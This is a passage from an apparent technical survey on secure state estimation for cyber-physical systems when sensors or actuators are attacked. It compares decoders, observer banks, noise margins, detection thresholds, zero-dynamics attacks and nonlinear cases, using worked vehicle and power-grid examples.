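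This approach works for every 2q-sparse observable linear plant, although the estimate approaches the true state gradually instead of reaching it after n steps. Its drawback is the number of observers it needs. The track needs five for the larger sets and ten for the smaller ones, while a plant with 35 sensors and q = 4 would need more than 23 million. Shoukry and colleagues describe a variant by Chong and colleagues that combines all the observers into one, but the number of outputs to compare is still combinatorial.

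The design remains in use because it can be built from any observer that already works for the plant. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) and *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (2026) use the same two banks, and the latter covers readings that arrive at irregular intervals. For noisy linear systems, *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) uses only the sets of p - q sensors and tests each set for attacks until one passes.

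### Using only the current readings

The newest methods do not store a window of past readings. Ballotta and colleagues call them online sparse observers in their survey and credit much of the work to papers by Cerone and colleagues from 2024 and 2026. According to the survey, neither Shoukry and Tabuada's observer nor an early design by Cerone and colleagues performed satisfactorily when it could use only the current readings. Later designs assume that the attacker adds the same amount to a sensor's reading at every step, so the observer needs to estimate only the starting state and one constant per sensor.

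One design, online proximal gradient descent, changes these estimates slightly to reduce the error in predicting the current readings. It then moves each attack estimate towards zero by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than that amount. If the amount is 0.5, for example, an estimate of 5 becomes 4.5 and an estimate of 0.3 becomes 0. This keeps most attack estimates at zero but makes the others too small.

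A second design, online proximal alternating minimisation, replaces the gradient step with a more exact calculation. It converges in fewer steps but must invert a matrix at each one. A third group, the Bregman methods, keeps the full attack estimates in memory and shrinks them only when predicting the readings, which avoids the bias.

Ballotta and colleagues say that convergence depends strongly on the plant's dynamics, and that proofs for the Bregman methods cover only systems with periodic behaviour. A full analysis with noise is also missing. Researchers are still studying whether online observers remain stable when attacks vary freely over time.

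### Choosing a decoder

An engineer can often combine the speed of a fast decoder with the certainty of an exact search. If the plant is 2q-sparse observable and at most q sensors are attacked, any state that contradicts at most q sensors must be the true one. A program can therefore run the convex decoder first, count the sensors that contradict its answer, and start an exact search only if there are more than q. In the example with gains of 10, 1 and 1, the convex decoder's answer of 0 contradicts two sensors, so the program would reject it.

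The table compares the methods without noise and with at most q corrupted sensors.

| Method | Recovery guaranteed if | Computation | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | the plant is 2q-sparse observable | one fit for each set of q sensors, at worst | few sensors or a small q |
| Imhotep-SMT | the plant is 2q-sparse observable | usually far fewer fits, but the time varies | larger plants that need an exact answer |
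| Convex decoder | the null-space condition holds | one convex problem per window | many sensors with similar responses |
| Event-triggered gradient method or observer | δ > (4/9)λ | many simple steps | small processors, after tests on the plant |
| Bank of observers | the plant is 2q-sparse observable | one observer for each set of p - q or p - 2q sensors | few sensors and a fixed time per step |
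| Online sparse observers | the attack is constant and the plant meets further conditions | one small update per reading | little memory and attacks that change slowly |

### When the attacker exceeds the budget

All these guarantees assume at most q corrupted sensors. Suppose the vehicle starts at 0 metres with a velocity of 1, so uncorrupted position sensors report 0 and then 1. The decoder allows for one corrupted sensor, but the attacker controls sensors 1 and 2 and makes both report 3 and then 4. The velocity sensors correctly report 1 at both steps.

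The false state (3,1) contradicts only sensor 3, so the exhaustive search and Imhotep-SMT return it and mark that honest sensor as corrupted. The convex decoder returns the same state, because its total error is 4.2 there and 8.5 at the true state. In a bank of observers, the set without sensor 3 has no lasting disagreement. Counting the contradicted sensors doesn't expose the error either, since one is within the budget. If the program then excludes sensor 3 from future estimates, it loses the only honest position sensor.

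Less coordinated attacks are easier to notice. If sensors 1 and 2 report unrelated false positions, every state contradicts at least two sensors, so an exact search with q = 1 finds no solution. But the convex decoder always returns a state, so the engineer has to count the contradicted sensors separately.

The number of contradicted sensors also shows how many sensors an attacker must control for the answer to be wrong. At least d sensors respond to the difference between any two states, so each of those sensors contradicts at least one of them. If the decoder's answer contradicts k sensors, any other state contradicts at least d - k. On the track, where d = 3, an answer that contradicts no sensors can be wrong only if the attacker controls at least three, while an answer that contradicts one can be wrong if the attacker controls two.

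## Noise and model error: from rank to margin

If a plant is 2q-sparse observable, two different states can't produce the same readings when at most q sensors are corrupted in each case. Ballotta and colleagues express this by calling the map from states and attacks to readings injective, which means that different inputs give different outputs. Injectivity doesn't guarantee that the outputs differ by much. If the readings from two states differ by less than the sensors' measurement error, a decoder can't reliably tell the states apart.

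### A full-rank system that noise defeats

Suppose an object is at rest in a plane and two sensors measure its position with the rows (1,0) and (1,0.01). The rank is 2, so exact readings determine both coordinates. The second coordinate is 100 times the difference between the two readings, so an error of 0.01 in one reading changes it by 1, and errors of 0.01 in both readings, in opposite directions, change it by 2.

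The smallest singular value of a matrix M measures this weakness. It is the smallest length Mz can have when z has length 1. Here it is about 0.007, so the object can move by 1 metre while the pair of readings changes by only 0.007. The matrix passes the rank test as long as this value is not zero, however small it is.

The margin σ of a plant for a budget q is the lowest value that the smallest singular value of the stacked observability matrix can take when 2q sensors are removed. The margin is positive exactly when the plant is 2q-sparse observable.

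For the vehicle on the track, with two time steps and q = 1, the margin is 1.07. The worst removal takes away both velocity sensors, although these sensors contribute nothing to the rank condition. Without them, the estimator must estimate velocity from the difference between noisy position measurements. With q = 0 the margin is 1.86, so planning for an attack reduces accuracy even when none occurs.

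The margin depends on units because it adds errors in metres to errors in metres per step. An engineer should first scale the state so that errors of equal size matter equally, and divide each sensor's readings by that sensor's noise level. Computing the margin takes one calculation for each set of 2q sensors. The faster eigenvector tests show whether the margin is zero, but not how large it is.

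### Noise divided by margin

Suppose every honest reading is within ε of the exact value. A decoder accepts a state x̂ if at least p - q sensors match the predictions from x̂ to within ε at every step. The true state x always passes, because at least p - q sensors are honest.

Any other accepted state also matches p - q sensors, and at least p - 2q of these are honest. Call this honest group R, and let O_R be its rows in the stack. Its readings are within ε of both O_R x and O_R x̂, so these two vectors differ by at most 2ε in each entry. They have (p - 2q)T entries, and the length of O_R(x̂ - x) is at least σ times the length of x̂ - x. Therefore

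‖x̂ - x‖ ≤ 2ε√((p - 2q)T) / σ.

*Attack-Resilient State Estimation in the Presence of Noise* (Pajic, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) proves this bound for a decoder that explains the measurements with the fewest corrupted sensors, allowing for noise. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the attack, so an attacker within the budget can't cause an arbitrarily large error.

On the track with ε = 0.1, the error bound is 0.46 for two steps. For ten steps the formula gives 0.60, because noise grows faster than the margin as the window lengthens. The error still can't exceed 0.46, since a state that fits all ten steps also fits the first two. An engineer can compute the bound for several window lengths and use the smallest.

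The convex decoder, which minimises a sum of error lengths instead of a count, has a weaker guarantee. If z is its error and W is the sum of the largest noise lengths of all the sensors, Pajic and colleagues show that

(sum of ‖O_i z‖ over honest sensors) ≤ (sum of ‖O_i z‖ over attacked sensors) + 2W.

On the track, the left-hand sum exceeds the attacked sensors' sum by at least 1.41 times the length of z, and W is 0.71, so the error is at most 1.0. This is about twice the bound for the exact search. The paper also gives a closed formula for some plants, but the track doesn't meet the formula's condition. *Resilient State Estimation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2019) likewise proposes a convex estimator whose error, under certain conditions, doesn't depend on the size of the attack.

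### An attack the size of the noise

With two more sensors measuring the object in the plane, the four rows are (1,0), (1,0.01), (1,0.02) and (1,0.03). Any two of them determine the position, so the rank condition allows one corrupted sensor, but the margin is still only 0.007.

Suppose the object is at (0,0) and the noise limit is 0.01. Sensors 1, 2 and 3 are honest and report -0.01, 0 and 0.01. The attacker makes sensor 4 report 0.04. The state (-0.02, 2) then fits all four readings to within 0.01. Other states fit too, but all of them have a second coordinate between 1 and 2. A decoder that looks for the fewest corrupted sensors therefore finds none and raises no alarm, although its estimate of the second coordinate is off by at least 1.

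The error can be larger if the attacker accepts some risk of discovery. Suppose the honest sensors report -0.01, 0.01 and 0, and sensor 4 reports 0.10. The true state fits every sensor but the fourth, and the state (-0.02, 4) fits every sensor but the third. The decoder cannot tell which is correct, and the false state is off by 4, almost exactly the bound. A report above 0.11 would not help the attacker, because no state could match both it and two honest sensors, so the most harmful false readings here are small.

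These examples occur only when the noise at the honest sensors is unlucky, but a worst-case bound has to allow for that. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) examines stealthy attacks on systems with bounded noise, and how the resulting errors change when the system authenticates sensor data only some of the time.

### Timing errors and a test on a vehicle

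If a computer samples its sensors late, the readings won't fit the model, even if the sensors are perfect. Pajic, Weimer and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Implementation of Attack-Resilient Cyberphysical Systems*, treat such errors as extra noise. They compare a model with perfectly regular sampling to one that includes the real delays, and bound the difference. Because the resulting error bound grows in proportion to the noise, an engineer can bound the effects of jitter, latency and unsynchronised clocks separately and add the bounds.

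They applied this to the LandShark, an electric ground vehicle with two wheel encoders and a GPS receiver. All three provide a speed, so the estimator could allow for one corrupted sensor. The GPS samples arrived up to 125 milliseconds off schedule, and the team set its error limit at 0.4 metres per second. For the encoders the limit was 0.1, which is 0.5 per cent of a top speed of 20 metres per second. (Elsewhere the article gives the top speed as 20 miles per hour, which would make the encoder error less than half as large.)

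In the experiment, the vehicle had to hold 1 metre per second while an attacker made one sensor at a time read 4 metres per second. It held the speed with the resilient estimator running, but not when the team switched to a simple observer for five seconds. The guarantee was much weaker than this performance, since the computed bound on the speed error was 0.72 metres per second, most of the commanded speed. Pajic and colleagues attribute most of the bound to irregular GPS timing.

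Simulations also gave errors far below the bound. Across 1,000 runs on each of 100 random systems, the largest error reached almost 20 per cent of the bound for systems with 10 states and 2 per cent for systems with 20 states. But the attacks were random, and the team could construct attacks that reached the bound for systems with up to three states. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how much error a capable attacker could cause in a larger system.

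Treating model error as bounded noise is also somewhat circular. A timing error has a larger effect when the state is large or changes quickly, so the noise limit assumes that the state stays within some range. The controller keeps it there using an estimate whose accuracy depends on the noise limit. An engineer therefore has to check that the state stays within range even when the estimation error is at its bound.

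### Random noise and a patient attacker

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a single reading can't prove that a sensor is corrupted, but the noise does have predictable averages. Mishra and colleagues run a Kalman filter, which combines predictions and readings according to their noise variances, on each set of p - q sensors. For each set, they average the squared residuals over a long window and compare the result with the value expected without an attack. They use the estimate from a set that passes this test.

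The set may still contain corrupted sensors. To see why its estimate is nevertheless good, take a state with one number and an honest sensor in the set that reads cx + v, where v is its noise. If the filter's error is e, the sensor's residual is ce + v, with the square

c²e² + 2cev + v².

The average of v² is known, and the average of the middle term tends to zero if e is independent of v. A normal average residual therefore implies a normal average of e². With several state variables, one honest sensor may not be enough, but p - 2q honest sensors are enough if the plant is 2q-sparse observable.

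Treating e and v as independent is an assumption about the attacker. Mishra and colleagues assume that the attacker knows A, C and the noise statistics and has unlimited computing power, but cannot foresee the honest sensors' noise. An attacker who could foresee it might steer the estimate so that e = -2v/c. The residual would then be -v, which has the same statistics as honest noise, so the estimate would pass the test.

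With high probability, the average squared error over a long enough window is at most slightly above that of a Kalman filter using the least informative set of p - q honest sensors. No estimator can guarantee a lower error than that filter's, because the attacker can make q sensors report only zeros, and then even an estimator that knew which sensors to ignore would have only the other p - q.

In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, detection and estimation require the same degrees of sparse observability as they do without noise. Detection covers only effective attacks, which raise the average squared error by more than a chosen allowance, so less harmful attacks may go undetected. In a test with 20 states, five sensors and two random attacks, the honest set of three sensors was the only one of the ten possible three-sensor sets to pass the detection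 check.

Halving the margin requires a window about 16 times as long, because the permitted deviation in the residual test is proportional to σ² and the random fluctuation of an average over N steps shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The theorem doesn't specify the window's length, and it limits only the average. Over 10,000 steps, an attacker could stay within an allowance of 0.01 while causing an error of 10 at a single step, which may be enough to crash a vehicle.

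### Worst-case bounds without full observability

*Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (Nakahira and Mo, 2018) requires only that the error stay bounded. It proves that this is possible if and only if the plant remains detectable after any 2q sensors are removed. As in the noiseless case, parts of the state that decay on their own need no sensors.

The estimator runs one observer for every set of p - q sensors. Each observer has a threshold equal to the largest residual that the permitted noise could cause on its own. If the residual ever exceeds this threshold, the set must contain a corrupted sensor, and the estimator permanently drops that observer. When errors are measured by their peak size, the final estimate of each state variable is halfway between the lowest and highest values from the remaining observers.

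A corrupted set can survive, but its estimate stays close to the honest set's. The two sets share at least p - 2q sensors, and both observers predict the readings of those sensors closely. The difference between their estimates therefore produces only small readings at the shared sensors, and detectability implies that such a difference is itself small.

Nakahira and Mo compared their method with four earlier ones on three simulated plants, each with one corrupted sensor. On the 14-node power grid under large random attacks, their average error over 100 steps was 11.2, against 13.8 for the observers of Chong and colleagues, 17.3 for the logic-based search of Shoukry and colleagues, and 49.0 for the estimator of Pajic and colleagues. On a ground vehicle, the logic-based search had a lower error than their method, 4.7 against 6.9. The vehicle had one position sensor and two speed sensors, so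 it doesn't meet Nakahira and Mo's own condition for q = 1. They avoided this problem in the tests by attacking only sensors that the plant could lose and still be observable.

| | Noise | Plant must be | What the estimator promises | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pajic and colleagues | bounded at each reading | 2q-sparse observable | every estimate within a computed distance of the truth | the exact search can be slow |
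| Mishra and colleagues | Gaussian, and the attacker can't foresee it | 2q-sparse observable | the lowest average squared error that anyone can guarantee | needs a long window and allows brief large errors |
| Nakahira and Mo | bounded in peak size or total energy | detectable after losing any 2q sensors | a finite worst-case error | one observer for each set of p - q sensors |

When a vehicle is near a wall, bounding the error of every estimate matters more than keeping the average error low. The average may matter more for a plant that responds slowly, and Gaussian noise is often a more realistic model there than noise with a strict limit.

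### When the model comes from data

Engineers often estimate A and C from recorded commands and readings, and small errors in these estimates can make the computed budget too high. Almost every pair of matrices has the largest possible budget, which means tolerating attacks on just under half the sensors, and random estimation errors turn exact zeros into small nonzero numbers. A rank test on the estimated matrices will therefore nearly always give this maximum, whatever the real plant's budget is.

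If system identification estimates the effect of position on velocity as 0.001 instead of 0, the level track looks like the very slightly sloping one. Its computed budget then rises from 1 to 2, but the margin for q = 2 is only 0.0007.

If the identified stack differs from the true one by a matrix whose largest singular value is at most η, Weyl's inequality for singular values implies that the true margin is at least the computed margin minus η. The data therefore support a budget only if its computed margin exceeds η. Here η is about 0.001, so the data support a budget of 1, whose margin is 1.07, but not a budget of 2, whose margin is 0.0007.

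Identification error also acts as noise that grows with the state. A state x produces readings that differ from the model's predictions by up to η‖x‖, and the decoder must tolerate this difference or it may reject the true state. With η = 0.001, this tolerance is 1 centimetre when the vehicle is 10 metres from the origin and 10 metres when it is 10 kilometres away.

Yan, Markovsky and Lygeros (2025), in *Secure Data Reconstruction*, skip the model and compare new readings directly with recorded ones. Suppose a vehicle on the track once started at 0 with a velocity of 1 while someone recorded three steps. The recording contains two overlapping windows of two steps:

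(0,1) (0,1) (0,1) (1,1) (1,1)

(1,2) (1,2) (1,2) (1,1) (1,1)

Every honest two-step window is a weighted sum of these two. For example, a vehicle that starts at 10 metres with a velocity of 2 gives -8 times the upper window plus 10 times the lower one. A recording of a parked vehicle would not be enough, because it contains no motion.

To correct a new window with up to k false entries, the method looks for a weighted sum of recorded windows that matches all but k of the new window's entries. Yan and colleagues prove that this correction is right if the matrix of recorded windows keeps its rank after any 2k rows are removed. In this example, that matrix is the stacked observability matrix times two independent states, so removing a sensor lowers the rank of the recorded matrix exactly when it lowers the rank of the observability matrix. If the attacker controls whole sensors instead of single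 entries, the condition on the recording is 2q-sparse observability.

Yan and colleagues also allow false entries in the recorded commands, which is a harder case. On the track, the last motor command in a window affects no reading inside that window. Deleting its row lowers the rank, so the rest of the window's data cannot correct a false value in that command. Their exact search is NP-hard, and they approximate it with convex methods similar to those used when the model is known. They also extend the approach to noisy data.

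The method requires a recording that no attacker has touched, because with a false recording it would accept false behaviour as normal. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) makes the same assumption for a trained program that discards suspicious readings. The program works without being told how many sensors are under attack, and the attacked sensors may change at every step. But the published tests use simulated trajectories of a single number, and the paper leaves attacks on the training data to future work.

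*Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents a method for learning a system while it is under attack. The attack occurs at each time step with probability below one half, so clean steps outnumber attacked ones over a long recording. The method treats a step as clean if the residual has stayed small for several steps in a row, which gives the effects of earlier attacks time to fade. It relies on redundancy across time rather than across sensors, so it does not protect against an attacker who permanently controls one sensor.

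### Choosing a threshold

A threshold that is too low rejects honest sensors, and one that is too high accepts false states. If honest readings are within ε of the truth and the decoder accepts differences of up to τ, the earlier argument gives an error of at most

(ε + τ)√((p - 2q)T) / σ.

The threshold τ must be at least ε to accept every honest reading. The largest error the controller can tolerate sets an upper limit on τ. On the track with ε = 0.1 and a tolerable error of 0.5, τ must lie between 0.1 and 0.118. If the tolerable error were 0.4, no threshold would satisfy both requirements, and the engineer would need better sensors or a larger margin.

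The same trade-off appears in identifying corrupted sensors. Pajic and colleagues flag a sensor only if its estimated attack is larger than noise and estimation error could explain. This test never flags an uncorrupted sensor, but it can miss real attacks. For a position sensor on the track, the test is certain to detect a constant offset only if the offset exceeds about 1.45 metres, although the sensor is accurate to 0.1 metres. *Attack-resilient state estimation for noisy dynamical systems* (Pajic, Lee and Pappas, 2017) also gives attack sizes above which identification is certain.

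With Gaussian noise, every threshold produces some false alarms. A program that tests one sensor every 20 milliseconds makes 180,000 tests an hour and, with a threshold of three standard deviations, raises about 490 false alarms in that time. At five standard deviations it raises about one every ten hours, but an attacker can then add larger offsets with little risk of detection. Averaging 100 readings before each test reduces the noise by a factor of ten if the errors are independent, but delays detection of a small constant offset by up to two seconds.

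The engineer should estimate the noise from attack-free recordings that cover the full range of speeds, temperatures and network loads. A threshold based only on quiet conditions would cause false alarms whenever the timing became irregular.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the program does next. If it warns an operator, it takes up their attention, and operators who see hundreds of false warnings may start to ignore them. If it automatically excludes the sensor, it can leave the plant unprotected. On the track, wrongly excluding one position sensor reduces the budget to 0.

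Permanent exclusion is especially risky in the scheme of Nakahira and Mo. When an attacker uses the whole budget, exactly one set of p - q sensors is entirely honest, and the error bound depends on keeping that set. If the noise exceeds its assumed limit once, the program may permanently drop it. Mishra and colleagues retest each set in every window, which allows an honest set to return after a false alarm but also readmits a corrupted set whenever the attacker behaves well for long enough.

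## Attacks on actuators, moving targets, constant biases and nonlinear plants

The rank condition of 2q-sparse observability assumes a linear plant, commands that arrive unaltered, and a fixed set of corrupted sensors that may report anything. The table gives the condition that replaces it when one of these assumptions changes, ignoring noise.

| What changes | What must hold instead |
|---|---|
| The attacker corrupts s sensors and also falsifies the commands to r actuators | After removing any 2s sensors, the remaining readings determine the state even if the commands to any 2r actuators are unknown |
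| The attacker may choose q different sensors at every step | Every nonzero difference in state changes more than 2q readings at some single step |
| The attacker adds a constant to the readings of q sensors | The plant is observable, and every difference in state that stays the same over time affects more than 2q sensors |
| The plant is nonlinear | After removing any 2q sensors, the remaining readings still fit only one state |

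### False commands

Suppose the engineer sends the commands u(t) and the attacker adds w(t) to them on the way, so that

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B(u(t) + w(t)).

The attacker falsifies the commands to at most r of the m actuators and the readings of at most s sensors. False commands change the plant's state, so knowing the starting state is no longer enough to calculate the current one. The estimator must either work out the false commands or estimate the current state without knowing them.

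A system is strongly observable if its readings determine the starting state even when the estimator knows none of the commands. For a linear system, this holds exactly when no sequence of commands can keep the readings at zero forever from a nonzero starting state. On the track, a single position sensor is enough. If it reads zero at every step, the vehicle never leaves position 0, so its velocity is also zero and the motor has done nothing. A velocity sensor is not enough, because it also reads zero for a vehicle parked at 10 metres.

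Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019), in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, call a system (r,s)-sparse strongly observable if it stays strongly observable when any s sensors are removed and the commands to any r actuators are unknown. They prove that an estimator can recover the state despite attacks on up to r actuators and s sensors, possibly with a delay, if and only if the system is (2r,2s)-sparse strongly observable. With r = 0, this is the condition for sensor attacks alone.

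The factor of two arises for the same reason as before. Suppose two explanations of the same readings have starting states that differ by z. Their false commands differ at no more than 2r actuators, and at most 2s sensors are corrupted under one explanation or the other. If a plant started at z and received the difference in commands, all the other sensors would therefore read zero. Strong observability rules this out unless z = 0. If the property fails, an attacker can split the 2r actuators and 2s sensors in half and make two different starting states explain the same readings, just as with sensors alone.

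The track has one motor, so the condition treats all its commands as unknown. Removing any two sensors leaves a position sensor, so the vehicle tolerates a corrupted sensor and a hijacked motor at the same time. However, the velocity estimate comes one step late. If honest position sensors report 10, 12 and 17, the velocity was 2 at the first step and 5 at the second, so the motor added 3. The velocity at the third step stays uncertain until the next reading, because the two velocity sensors may disagree and either could be the corrupted one.

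Fewer than half of the sensors can be corrupted, but Showkatbakhsh and colleagues point out that on some plants, including the track, the number of hijacked actuators r can be as large as m, the total number of actuators. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost every plant can tolerate ⌈p/2 - 1⌉ attacks on sensors and actuators combined. In their simulations of a random system with 15 states, 10 actuators and 10 sensors, each additional hijacked actuator reduced the number of corrupted sensors that the convex decoder could handle. On the 14-node power grid, however, the number of hijacked generators made almost no difference. The grid resembles the track in that false power inputs change the generators' frequencies, and the sensors respond one step later, when the rotor angles change. The team counted a run as successful if the decoder recovered the states with a delay of one step.

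That decoder adds the sizes of the sensor attacks to the weighted sizes of the actuator attacks. Fawzi and colleagues had no systematic way to find the weight and chose it by trial, using 10 for the random system and 0.001 for the grid. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues instead extend the logic-based search by giving each actuator, as well as each sensor, a true-or-false variable.

Yang, Murguia and colleagues (2019), in *An Unknown Input Multi-Observer Approach for Estimation and Control under Adversarial Attacks*, use banks of observers that work without knowing the commands. In their example, a plant with two states has one actuator and four sensors, and the attacker controls the actuator and one sensor. Ten observers, one for each set of three sensors and one for each pair, recover the state. The plant is easy because any two of its sensors determine the state from a single step. The method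 also requires rank(CB) = rank(B) for each set of sensors, so every command must affect the next reading. The three position sensors on the track don't meet this condition, because the motor changes the velocity first and the position a step later. They do meet the condition of Showkatbakhsh and colleagues for one corrupted sensor, but the observers of Yang and colleagues estimate the current state without a delay.

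Knowing the state doesn't restore control of the plant. An estimator on the track could give the vehicle's position precisely while the attacker drove it into a wall. Yang and colleagues handle this by switching off any actuators that the estimate shows are under attack and controlling the plant with the rest. The remaining actuators must be able to stabilise the plant under any pattern of switching, because an attacker can get an actuator switched back on by pausing the false commands.

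### Attacks hidden in the zero dynamics

Strong observability fails when some starting state and some commands together produce zero readings. Control engineers call these hidden motions the plant's zero dynamics. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo proved in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) that an attack is undetectable if and only if it excites nothing but the zero dynamics.

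Suppose the vehicle's only sensor reports twice the position minus the velocity. The vehicle is at rest at position 0 when an attacker takes over the motor and sends the commands 4, 12 and 36.

| Step | True position and velocity | Reading | State of an unattacked vehicle with the same readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | -1, -2 |
| 1 | 0, 4 | -4 | -3, -2 |
| 2 | 4, 16 | -8 | -5, -2 |
| 3 | 20, 52 | -12 | -7, -2 |

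The readings are exactly those of a vehicle that started at -1 and is rolling backwards at 2 metres per step. The true vehicle is speeding away in the other direction, and the gap between the two states triples at every step. The factor 3 is an invariant zero of this plant, which means a number λ for which some x₀ and w₀, not both zero, satisfy

(λI - A)x₀ = Bw₀ and Cx₀ = 0.

Here x₀ = (1,2) and w₀ = 4. If |λ| < 1, the gap shrinks and the attack does little harm.

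An operator who had watched the vehicle stand still would notice that it suddenly seemed to roll. But the attacker can make the attack 1,000 times smaller. The apparent speed is then 2 millimetres per step, which ordinary sensor noise would hide, yet the gap in position after ten steps is still 59 metres.

Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the plant and its full state at all times. They compare three kinds of monitor. A static monitor checks the readings from each moment separately and can't detect an attack that affects only the plant's dynamics. A dynamic monitor compares readings over time. An active monitor also injects test signals, but these don't help against this attacker, who can design an undetectable attack without knowing them. As examples of undetectable attacks, they design one that destabilises a three-generator power network and another that steals water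 from a reservoir in a model supply network. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) likewise describes zero-dynamics attacks as perfectly stealthy against detectors based on the gap between readings and predictions.

Detecting attacks on a given set of sensors and actuators requires that the plant have no invariant zeros when that set is treated as unknown inputs. Identifying the attacked components is harder because it requires that the plant have no invariant zeros for any two possible sets taken together. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) notes that this is hard to verify because there are so many pairs. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues show that the identification condition is equivalent to their own, so if an estimator can always identify the attack on a plant, it can also recover the state.

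### Corrupted sensors that change from step to step

Now suppose that the commands are true again but the attacker may choose a new set of up to q sensors at every step. Two starting states that differ by z are then confusable if, at each step separately, at most 2q sensors read differently. The attacker splits those sensors into two halves, and the split can be different every time. So q attacks are correctable if and only if, for every nonzero z,

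|supp(CA^t z)| > 2q for at least one step t in the window.

Here more than 2q sensors must respond at the same moment, whereas with a fixed set of corrupted sensors the responses may be spread over the whole window.

Letting the set of attacked sensors change over time can reduce the budget from its largest possible value to 0. In the cyclic plant of Fawzi and colleagues described earlier, n sensors each measure one place on a ring while the state's values move round it. The budget for a fixed set is ⌈n/2 - 1⌉, or two sensors out of five, because every nonzero value passes every sensor within n steps. But if z has only one nonzero entry, just one sensor responds at each step. An attacker who can follow that entry round the ring needs only one sensor at a time to imitate a change of state perfectly, so the budget falls to 0 and even detection is impossible.

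On the track, the budget is still 1 when the attacker can switch sensors, because a difference in position affects three sensors at every step and any difference in velocity affects all five at one of the first two steps. However, the decoder must count the contradicted sensors at each step rather than over the whole window. Suppose the vehicle starts at 10 metres with a velocity of 2, and the attacker adds 5 metres to sensor 1 at the first step and to sensor 2 at the second. The true state contradicts two sensors over the window, so a search that allows only one corrupted sensor over the window finds no solution.

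The two budgets agree on a large class of plants if the window is long enough. Fawzi and colleagues' proof of their eigenvector test uses the fact that, when all eigenvalues of A have different absolute values, the direction of A^t z approaches that of one eigenvector. Once t is large enough, all sensors that respond to that eigenvector respond to A^t z simultaneously. If the plant meets the fixed-set condition, there are more than 2q such sensors. The argument does not apply to the ring because all its eigenvalues have absolute value 1.

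*Secure Estimation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles against Adversarial Cyber Attacks* (2016) applies the feedback method described earlier to moving attacks. The plant can tolerate ⌈p/2 - 1⌉ moving attacks if C has full rank and no zero rows, and the feedback gives the plant distinct positive eigenvalues and keeps it observable. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) gives the same result and notes that this is also the maximum for a fixed set of attacked sensors.

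However, n steps of readings may no longer be enough when the attacker can switch sensors between steps. Suppose the state has two numbers, and the first doubles at every step while the second stays constant. Two sensors report the first number minus the second, and two report the first minus twice the second. Each sensor alone determines the state in two steps, so the plant tolerates one fixed corrupted sensor. For z = (1,1), the four readings are (0,0,-1,-1) and then (1,1,0,0). Only two readings are nonzero at each step, so two steps don't protect against a moving attacker. At the third step the readings are (3,3,2,2), and the plant can then tolerate one corrupted sensor per step.

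Moving attacks on actuators are less well understood. Ballotta and colleagues report that if a plant's starting state is known and the infinite record of readings determines the false commands, then those commands can be recovered after some finite delay. Nobody has a practical bound on that delay, whereas it is at most n steps when the set of attacked actuators is fixed.

The case for assuming a fixed set of attacked sensors is weaker for slow plants. It usually rests on seizing a sensor taking far longer than collecting a window of readings, but a slow plant's window may last hours or days. The argument also fails for an attacker on a shared network who can alter a few messages per step from any sensors. An engineer can still use a fixed-set decoder by setting q to the number of sensors whose messages such an attacker could alter during the whole window. This favours short windows, in which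 the attacker can reach fewer sensors.

### Constant biases

An attacker may also be more limited than the basic model assumes. Ballotta and colleagues consider sensor attacks that stay constant over the window, on the grounds that attacks often change more slowly than the plant. A longer window then adds equations but no new unknowns, although this does not guarantee that the state can be recovered, however long the window.

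For some plants it does, even if every sensor is biased. Take a motor's temperature above its surroundings, which halves at every step, and a single thermometer. If the thermometer reports 60 and then 35, the true excess fell by 25, so it was 50 at the start and the bias is 10. The change between readings cancels the bias. In general, the changes are

y(t+1) - y(t) = CA^t(A - I)x(0).

If the plant is observable and A doesn't have the eigenvalue 1, A - I has an inverse and the changes determine the state.

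If A has eigenvalue 1, some nonzero v satisfies Av = v. Starting at x + v instead of x then adds the constant Cv to the readings at every time step, and constant sensor biases could do the same. Without a limit on the number of biased sensors, no estimator can tell these cases apart.

For an observable plant, limiting the number of biased sensors to q restores recovery if and only if more than 2q sensors respond to every nonzero v with Av = v. If two states explain the same readings under different constant biases, their difference z produces readings that never change, and observability then implies that Az = z. On the track, the eigenvector (1,0) affects only the three position sensors, so recovery tolerates one biased sensor, the same number as for arbitrary attacks.

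Ballotta and colleagues name two applications in which the eigenvalue 1 occurs. In consensus algorithms, agents repeatedly replace their values with weighted averages of their neighbours' values. Adding 5 to every value also adds 5 to every average, so the shift persists. The other application is the 14-node power grid, where an equal shift of all the rotor angles also persists. In the version with 35 sensors, even a constant bias on the rotor-angle sensor is therefore undetectable.

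The assumption is risky because the attacker decides whether it holds. An attacker on the thermometer could add 10 and then 5, so that the false part halves along with the true one. The readings would be 60 and 30, which an estimator looking for a constant bias would attribute to a true value of 60 with no bias. The online sparse observers described earlier rely on this assumption, so they suit faults and crude attacks better than attacks by someone who has studied the plant.

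### Nonlinear plants

As the comparison with codes showed, nonlinear plants without noise need the same redundancy as linear ones: q attacks are correctable if and only if the map from states to readings remains injective after any 2q sensors are removed. The rank test no longer applies, because it compares each state only with zero, which is enough for linear plants, but nonlinear plants require comparing every pair of states.

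Applying the rank test to a linear approximation can give the wrong budget. Suppose four beacons in a plane each measure their distance to a stationary object. Near a typical position, changes in any two distances determine a small movement, so the approximation stays observable after any two beacons are removed, which suggests a budget of 1. But two distances fit two positions, mirror images across the line through the two beacons. If beacons 1 and 2 are honest, beacon 3 reports the distance to the mirror image and beacon 4 reports the distance to the true position, then either beacon 3 or beacon 4 could be the corrupted one. Correcting one attack requires five beacons, with no three on a line.

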